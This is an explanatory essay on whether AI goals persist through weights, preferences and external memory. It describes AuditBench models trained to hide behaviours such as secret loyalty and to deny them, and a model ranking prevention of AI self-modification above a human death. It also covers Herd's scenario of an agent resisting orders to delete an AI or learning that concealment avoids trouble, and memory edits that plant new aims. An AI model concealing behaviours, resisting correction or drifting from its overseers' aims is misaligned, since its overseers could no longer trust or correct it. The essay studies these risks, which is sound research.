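Drexler starts from the premise that a selection process determines what survives, and therefore what exists. Evolution selects whole organisms. Those that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so every mental ability in animals developed to serve survival and reproduction. In AI development, training keeps weights that reduce the loss, and engineers keep the designs, data and training methods that produce useful systems. None of this rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler compares the resulting systems to domestic animals such as dairy cattle, which give far more milk than their wild ancestors did but depend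 on people to manage them.

He concludes that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence to a task when someone gives them one. They may need lasting knowledge and skills, but he sees no need for a lasting self. In what he calls fleet learning, many copies of a system pool their experience and all receive the same updated weights, so knowledge carries over from past use even if no individual copy survives. Fleet learning is also an exception to premise 3, since the updated weights record some information about earlier conversations.

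Drexler allows for exceptions, which he calls "contingent agency". A system can acquire goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour through reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of the people in its training text, designs meant to maintain a goal, or the pursuit of profit by companies and AI systems. He thinks developers and governments can deal with these cases because they arise from particular choices. Even with reinforcement learning, he says, people specify the reward from outside, and a system trained to win a game is not trained to want to play often, or at all.

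This is a good argument that AI systems are unlikely to have a survival instinct that organises everything else they do, but a much weaker argument against lasting goals in general. Breeders selected border collies for usefulness, yet a border collie with no sheep will try to round up ducks or children. Similarly, a game-playing system may have no goal of starting a game, but it will try to win every game its owner starts, and it needs no memory of earlier games to do so.

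Drexler's own main worry depends on a tendency of this kind. He expects selection to produce systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want, in ways that weaken their judgement and independence, as social media algorithms optimized for engagement have done. A tendency to please is a disposition in the weights, and it would operate in every conversation.

He also claims less than the original title suggests. He says that AI systems do behave in goal-directed ways, and that his case requires only that *some* ways of building highly capable AI keep it under control. That could be true even if a particular model on sale today had a harmful goal in its weights. Finding out whether it did would require testing the model.

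### Behaviours that researchers trained in on purpose

The most direct way to find out whether weights can hold something like a goal is to train one into them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. It used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, producing 56 models. The main models all started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and learned to play a fictional AI system called PRISM-4.

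Half of the models first learned the behaviour from examples. The researchers had a version of Claude act it out in 3,000 conversations and mixed these with 3,000 ordinary ones, so that these models would behave normally most of the time. They first trained the other half on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues (2025).

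Many of the models readily admitted their behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore took conversations in which a model had confessed when prompted, rewrote its replies to remove the admission, and trained the models further on the edited versions. This second round also included chats that showed the behaviour, so every model was eventually trained on examples of it. After this round, the models confessed much less often.

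To test whether the behaviour had survived, the researchers gave each model 50 situations designed to bring it out, and another language model scored the responses from 0 to 10. Every trained model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. The instructions identified the model as PRISM-4 from Nexus Research but did not mention the behaviour, so it had to come from the weights.

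The models that learned from documents might still have behaved differently under another name, since they had in effect read about a character and then been told to be that character. On the simulator view, the goal would then belong to the character PRISM-4, and the weights would contain a description of PRISM-4 that any prompt with the right name could activate. This makes little difference to how long the goal lasts in practice, because a company normally puts the same name at the top of every conversation.

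A goal in the weights is also harder to find than one in a system prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model at length and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The success rate was highest, at 58.0%, when the investigator could also use a tool that had the model complete many varied plain-text openings. The gain came mostly from models trained on documents. It largely disappeared for models trained on examples and then given the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession.

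These results show that training can install a tendency that appears across separate conversations and that the model does not admit to. Flattery looks more like a habit than a goal, while secret loyalty to a country at least favours one outcome in the world. The tests scored how strongly the models showed a behaviour when the situation invited it. They did not check whether the models would find a way round obstacles, as the behavioural account of goals would require. The researchers trained the models on examples, documents and replies marked as good or bad, so the experiment does not test porby's concern about sparse rewards.

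### Preferences that recur in separate prompts

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that nobody had deliberately trained into language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented them in pairs to 23 models. For each pair, they asked which event the model would prefer and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to choose whichever came first.

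They then tried to explain all of a model's answers with a single scale. Each outcome gets an average value $m$ and a spread $s$, which allows for some inconsistency. To compare outcome 1 with outcome 2, the researchers divide the difference between the averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

The standard normal curve then converts $z$ into the probability that the model prefers outcome 1. If both spreads are 1 and outcome 1 is worth one unit more than outcome 2, the model should choose outcome 1 about 76% of the time.

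A single scale fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

Each answer came from a separate prompt, so when the model compared the holiday with the bicycle, it had no record of having chosen the parrot over the holiday. The answers still formed a consistent ranking, which must therefore have come from the weights.

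Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as worth roughly ten American lives, although it may deny favouring any country if asked directly. They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest value on their own scale more than 60% of the time.

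### Rankings that change with the task

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether a single scale describes a model's preferences. If a model has one ranking but applies it inconsistently, the formula predicts how often cycles should occur by accident. The researchers found significantly more inconsistency than that in every combination of model and dataset, even when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed. This is compatible with the low rate that Mazeika and colleagues reported, since cycles can be rare but still occur more often than they would by accident. The excess inconsistency suggests that a model has several rankings and that the comparison itself affects which one applies. Such an agent might not favour any one outcome throughout.

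Boudry contrasts animal drives with the targets of software and calls only the drives "context-invariant". In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how much context matters by having models choose between the same pairs of outcomes with no writing task and within tasks such as a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The experiments covered five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more than 1.2 million choices.

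The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from two different tasks (1 would mean an identical order). But 60.8% of the outcomes moved significantly up or down between at least two tasks. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed more. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and the amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled between some tasks.

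Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the most. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other tasks.

Random variation does not fully explain these differences. In a related test, in which Llama 3.3 70B compared countries, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of cases, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model chose its words. Trhlik and colleagues do not know whether the task changes the model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user would like to read.

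The results partly support both porby and Mazeika et al. Every model preferred some outcomes to others whatever it was writing. That is more than porby's argument predicts for a pure predictor, but these models had all received further training. Many of the finer preferences depended on the task, as porby would expect. But a preference that depends on context can still last. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 protects AI systems from modification whenever it writes a school essay, it will do so in next month's school essays too. Such a preference would matter most if a developer had tested the model only on other tasks.

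### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

A preference that appears only when someone asks about it would not be much of a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, in four areas. Three involved saving lives that differed by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth involved government policies. A single scale predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

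The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. In the prompt, each task was a competition, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models compared the two entries blind.

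| What the two prompts compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a strong effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| Being told it is "world-class", against being told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The models worked no better for outcomes they ranked high (51.2%, indistinguishable from chance). They could do better work, since a plea for effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent answers about its preferences are not evidence that those preferences motivate it in other situations.

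Their experiment could easily miss a real preference. Most of the prizes were good causes, and a person who cared more about saving dogs than bees might still write an equally good essay for either. Other kinds of behaviour may be more sensitive to preferences. As Zhou and Ackerman report, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, although the results for the quality of their work were mixed or null. None of the seven models tested was among the most capable at the time.

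*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in strategic games. Preferences that the researchers had measured in separate tasks did not consistently account for how the agents played. Agents with similar priorities could act differently because they differed in how far ahead they planned, how consistently they chose and how strongly they reacted to earlier moves. The result shows that a list of preferences is not enough to predict what an agent will do, wherever the preferences come from. It doesn't show that weights lack goals, because these agents got their priorities from written instructions.

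The results for harmful causes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment are the best evidence that something in the weights affected the quality of the models' work. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and they removed outright refusals before comparing the entries. The remaining entries were worse than those written for no cause, and the summaries of grant proposals won only 29.9% of their comparisons. The models did poor work for bad sponsors without any instruction in the prompt to do so, in separate conversations and with no memory of having done it before.

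## Memory that outlasts a conversation

Training can make a model do poor work for a whole class of sponsors, but the model cannot learn from training that a library asked for a particular website last Tuesday. A goal based on that request can outlast the conversation only if something outside the model stores it and puts it back into the context. Companies now offer several ways to do this.

| What the system stores | Who writes it | Who can read it | How long it lasts | A goal it could hold |
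|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning from earlier turns | The model | Compatible models; OpenAI hides the text from developers | One conversation | Keeping to a secret choice in a game |
| A summary of old turns | The model, or the developer's own software | The model; OpenAI's version is unreadable to developers | Until a newer summary replaces it | The current task and its next steps |
| Notes about a user | Mainly the model | The user and the model | Across conversations, until somebody deletes them | Helping the user train for a marathon |
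| An agent's files | The model, the user or both | Anyone with access to the storage | Until somebody deletes them | Finishing a project that takes weeks |

### Private reasoning kept between turns

Gemini lost its Hangman word, "GALAXY", apparently because its private reasoning was no longer in the context on the next turn. Some newer systems keep this reasoning. OpenAI says that its models released before GPT-5.6 start each turn without the reasoning from earlier turns unless the developer arranges otherwise, while the GPT-5.6 models get it back by default. If the developer doesn't want OpenAI to store the conversation, the server returns the reasoning to the developer's program in encrypted form, and the program sends it back with the next request. The model can therefore read what it privately wrote a turn earlier even when the service is stateless.

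Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes stricter conditions for the company's newest models. The server accepts a block of earlier reasoning only if the system prompt, the list of tools and every message before that block are unchanged. If a programmer has edited any of them, the request can fail, or the server can drop the reasoning and the model answers without it. A programmer can still forge an earlier reply, but cannot count on combining it with the genuine reasoning that came afterwards.

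The reasoning also works only with certain models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1. Suppose Fable 5.1 has privately chosen a teapot in a game of twenty questions, and the developer switches to Opus 5.5 for one turn. Opus 5.5 might answer as if the object were a watering can. When the developer switches back, Fable 5.1 regains its old reasoning and returns to the teapot. As Kocakir and Ugurdag point out, keeping the reasoning helps only if the model wrote its choice down there.

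### Summaries that replace old context

When a conversation grows too long, software can replace its older turns with a summary. This is called compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary on the company's server, either when the developer asks for it or when the input passes a set length. Compaction can be useful even when there is space left, because Anthropic finds that the quality of replies declines as a conversation grows. Developers can keep the last few turns word for word, and Anthropic recommends that they write their own summary instructions when the default summary leaves out something a later turn needs.

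A summary of a conversation can leave out a goal. Suppose a user mentions a two-hour limit on bookings once, at the start, and nobody brings it up again for a week. The summary has to include the limit even though nothing recent depends on it. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so an omission is permanent unless the limit also appears somewhere else. If each summary kept the limit with probability 0.98, its chance of surviving fifty summaries would be $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. An instruction in the system prompt is safer because the software summarises only the conversation turns.

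OpenAI offers a version in which the summary is an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" forward and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". A developer could read every message an agent wrote and still not know what aim this item passed on. Engineering decisions determine some of what survives. When OpenAI's server compacts a conversation automatically, the item keeps the descriptions of any tools the developer added along the way, but after a manual compaction the developer has to supply them again.

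Software can also delete old context without summarising it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules that clear old tool results, such as the contents of files, or old blocks of reasoning. A private choice recorded only in that reasoning would be lost too.

### Notes about a user

ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts about a user and insights from past chats in a database the user can inspect. Kocakir and Ugurdag consider it unsuitable for keeping a secret from the user, but it can still hold a goal. For example, a note that someone is training for a marathon in May might lead ChatGPT to recommend an early night when the person asks about films. This goal came from the user, and it affects the conversation only if the software retrieves the note.

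Retrieval can make such goals patchy. In a comment on Herd's AI safety essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), the writer Gwern noted that users reported ChatGPT either knew something from another session or did not know it at all. Gwern took this as a sign that the software was looking up stored text. If OpenAI had been adjusting the weights for each user, one would expect vaguer recollections drawn from many sessions at once.

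### One goal, two sessions

Agents that work on long projects usually need more than notes about a user. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a folder in which it can create, edit, rename and delete files. Claude only requests these operations, and the developer's program carries them out and decides where to store the files. Whenever the tool is on, Anthropic's server adds an instruction telling Claude to look in the folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context might be reset at any moment.

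Suppose a library wants a website where people can book its meeting rooms for up to two hours. Following the pattern that Anthropic recommends for software projects, the work could go like this:

1. In the first session, the library's request is in the context. The model writes a file with the purpose of the site, the two-hour limit, a checklist of features and an empty progress log. The developer's program saves it.
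2. The model builds the calendar, tests it, ticks it off and adds to the log that the booking form comes next.
3. The session ends and the program discards the conversation, including the key-value cache. No computation about the library is now running anywhere. The goal exists as text on a disk and in whatever the half-finished site reveals.
4. The next morning, the program makes a new call with the message "Continue". The model asks to see the folder, the program returns a list of files, the model asks for the one about the library, and the program puts its contents into the context.
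5. The model writes a booking form that rejects a three-hour meeting.

In step 5, the two-hour limit is text in the context, just as it was in the first session. The weights supply the programming skill and the tendency to follow such notes. The saved code also preserves arbitrary choices from the first day, such as the name of a database table.

The log must be accurate because the second session has no other memory of the first. Anthropic therefore advises developers to have the agent work on one feature at a time and tick it off only after testing the whole feature. If the first session had ticked off a broken calendar, the second would probably have moved on to the form. The agent would then have been working to complete a checklist rather than to build a working site.

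According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of the programming agent Claude Code begins with a fresh context. The agent can draw on files of standing instructions that the user writes and notes that Claude writes for itself after corrections.

A restart can help preserve a goal, since erasing a long history reduced drift in the stock-market experiment. A progress log that repeated the original instruction would protect the goal, but one that listed a series of off-target purchases as successes would undermine it. As in the Hangman tests, a memory helps only if it stores the right information.

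### A compiler written in nearly 2,000 sessions

Early in 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. He explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that a loop of a few lines kept each agent going. Whenever a session ended, the loop started a new one with the same prompt. In the prompt, Carlini told Claude to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and carry on until the result was perfect.

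The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, which cost just under $20,000. They wrote 100,000 lines of code that could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

No agent managed the others. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file named after the task, and removed the file when it had finished. Progress files recorded the state of the work for each new session, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

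Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He says they had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would "solve the wrong problem". A new session could run the tests, see which ones failed and work out what needed doing, much as the flatmate wanted milk again whenever she saw the empty carton.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failures. But compiling Linux was a single huge task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini then had an established compiler compile most of the Linux files in each test and the new compiler compile a random selection, which gave the agents different bugs to find. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so he added stricter automatic checks. He kept repairing the setup that kept the sessions working toward the goal, though he did not direct the sessions themselves.

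### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days. It contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

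No agent's context could have held the whole project. The agents produced roughly six billion tokens. Even split among a hundred agents, that would be 60 million tokens each on average, sixty times what Claude Fable 5.2 can take in at once.

In the first attempts, which failed, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of statements with the final theorem at the top. An agent can split a statement into smaller ones and prove that together they imply the original. Other agents can then query the platform for open statements that are ready to work on. Once every statement below the theorem has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as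 proved.

The team also changed the software that ran the agents, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the aim stayed the same, and the earlier agents are very unlikely to have failed because they forgot which theorem they were trying to prove. They lacked a reliable record of what they had done and what remained, and a project of this size requires storing the sub-goals as well as the goal.

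Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run that began on August 7, when the one-line statement of the theorem went to the top of the graph. People wrote no other Lean code during the run. On the tenth day, a Sunday, an agent took just over two hours to finish a step that another agent had expected to take weeks. It explained that "a proof I had written on Friday" already contained the difficult part. Whatever "I" refers to here, Friday's work was still available because the system had stored it. At about 10 p.m. on August 17, the last open statement closed, and over the next few minutes several agents separately checked the status of the final theorem, which one of them called "the campaign's goal".

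Peng also had the goal. He had set out to test whether Claude could make progress on the theorem, and during the run he occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. After the failed attempts, people had decided to try again with a different platform.

A second run used neither Prove2Me nor a human director. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens. Their prompt listed the theorem and 59 milestones to prove. One agent led and 999 helped. They stored their code in a shared repository and used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work.

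The goal therefore lasted without a person steering the agents, but people had chosen the milestones and supplied 47 lemmas from the first proof. The software also sent the lead agent 19 reminders, about one every 90 minutes, that gave the time left and encouraged it to keep going. The run doesn't show whether the lead would have continued without them. It's also unclear which change made Peng's guidance unnecessary, since the model was newer and the team far larger.

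### How memory could change an agent's aims

In these projects, memory preserved a goal that people had set. Herd argues in his essay that memory will also let an agent's beliefs and aims change after training. He uses "memory" to mean anything an AI system learns while in use that lasts beyond a single session.

He first argues that developers will add memory that outlasts a conversation because it is so useful. A person with dense amnesia could do simple office work from written instructions, but would never learn to spot the common errors. Once a model has worked out something difficult, a company won't want to pay for the same reasoning again.

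A new belief can change how an agent acts on a value it already holds. Herd mentions children who become vegetarian when they learn that meat comes from killing animals. Such a child may have disliked cruelty all along. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, and store that conclusion in memory. It might then resist an order to delete an AI system, even though its weights had not changed.

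Herd thinks such beliefs would be hard to filter out because an agent learns them the same way it learns useful facts. The agent needs memory to keep track of which folder the reports go in, and that same memory could hold the lesson that concealing an action avoids trouble.

He also describes "value crystallization", in which an agent with several vague values could reflect on them, remember its conclusions and gradually settle on a more consistent set. Herd says the result could be good or bad and might depend on the order of events. In the discussion under the essay, he adds that training the underlying model well would still matter.

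This might begin in a less dramatic way. Suppose a travel assistant has no preference between trains and planes. One customer thanks it for suggesting a train, and it writes in its memory that customers prefer trains. It then suggests trains more often, receives more thanks for them and strengthens the note. The fruit-picking imitator acquired a goal from its own record in much the same way, but here one customer's thanks affects what the assistant suggests to others. This tendency would disappear if somebody deleted the note, unlike the one that training gave the earlier travel assistant.

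In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, and he thought agents weren't yet competent enough to do so. That part of the essay is out of date, since Claude now decides what to write in its memory files. Herd offers little evidence that aims actually shift. He cites reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but says he has not examined them closely. He proposes giving an agent a memory in a text-based virtual world and tracking how its beliefs and values change.

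The mechanism is plausible, because text in the context already affects which goals a model pursues, and a memory puts the same text into many conversations. The experiments with coding agents suggest that a note would have more lasting influence if it agreed with the model's trained values. That makes Herd's example about AI systems worrying, because the stored belief is compatible with the trained value of protecting people but extends it to something the developers never intended.

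### Whether the goal belongs to the model

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the goal belongs to the surrounding program. On this view, the model only answers one request after another, and the files and the loop combine the answers into a project. Perrier and Bennett argue similarly, attributing an agent's persistence to how software selects and summarises earlier text.

If "the model" means only the weights and forward passes, the sceptic is right that goals arising after training don't persist in it. The weights contain nothing about a particular library's meeting rooms, for example. But this conclusion follows from how the sceptic defines the model, and we can't use it to predict how the agent will behave.

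The surrounding program probably doesn't have the goal either. Carlini's loop would have run the same way if the prompt had requested a poem, and it ran the same way whether or not the compiler worked. His prompt file described the outcome but could not fix a bug. When he tried the same project with earlier Claude 4 models, the first could barely produce a working compiler. Much of the ability to get past obstacles therefore came from the model.

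One agent accidentally shut down the program that ran its loop. The prompt, code and weights were still there, but that agent did no more work. So on the behavioural account, the goal belonged to the combination of model, files, tests and loop. The combination can also include people. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, calls a project on the platform a "mission" that people and AI agents can work on together.

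On the representational account, the answer depends partly on whether the model trusts its files as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook. Claude receives its memory files as tool results, which Anthropic also tells developers to use for files that a user wouldn't expect Claude to trust. But Claude is also instructed to consult its memory folder first, which encourages it to rely on what it finds there. A model might therefore rely on its notes without giving them the authority of a system prompt.

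The choice of boundary affects testing. A company that examines a model before release can discover tendencies in the weights, such as flattery, but not what a customer's agent will have written in its files six months later. Somebody has to test the model together with its memory, and test it again as the memory grows.

### Deleting or editing the memory

If somebody deleted the library's file overnight, the model would find an empty folder in the next session. It could infer from the half-built site that the library wanted a way to book rooms, but it couldn't know about the two-hour limit unless it appeared in the code.

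Deleting an agent's memory can help show whether a goal comes from its weights, but only if the developer removes every other trace of the goal. In the second Fermat run, the goal was in the prompt, and the agents' work was spread over a repository, a database and 1,000 separate contexts, so erasing one agent's context would have changed little. After its notes were deleted, an agent whose weights favoured a particular supplier might also write that preference into a new file, which would then look like the cause.

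An edit can do more damage than a deletion, because nothing may seem to be missing. If someone changed "two hours" to "three hours", the agent would probably build the wrong form in the next session. Anthropic leaves the storage of memory files to the developer, so anyone who can write to that storage can give the agent a new aim that lasts until somebody notices. Routine maintenance can also remove a goal. Anthropic suggests deleting memory files that have gone unread for a long time, which could easily include a note to renew a licence every three years.

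Deleting malicious text from a conversation may not remove a goal it planted, because the model could have already copied that goal into its later reasoning. Anthropic therefore tells developers who delete such text to delete every reasoning block after it as well.
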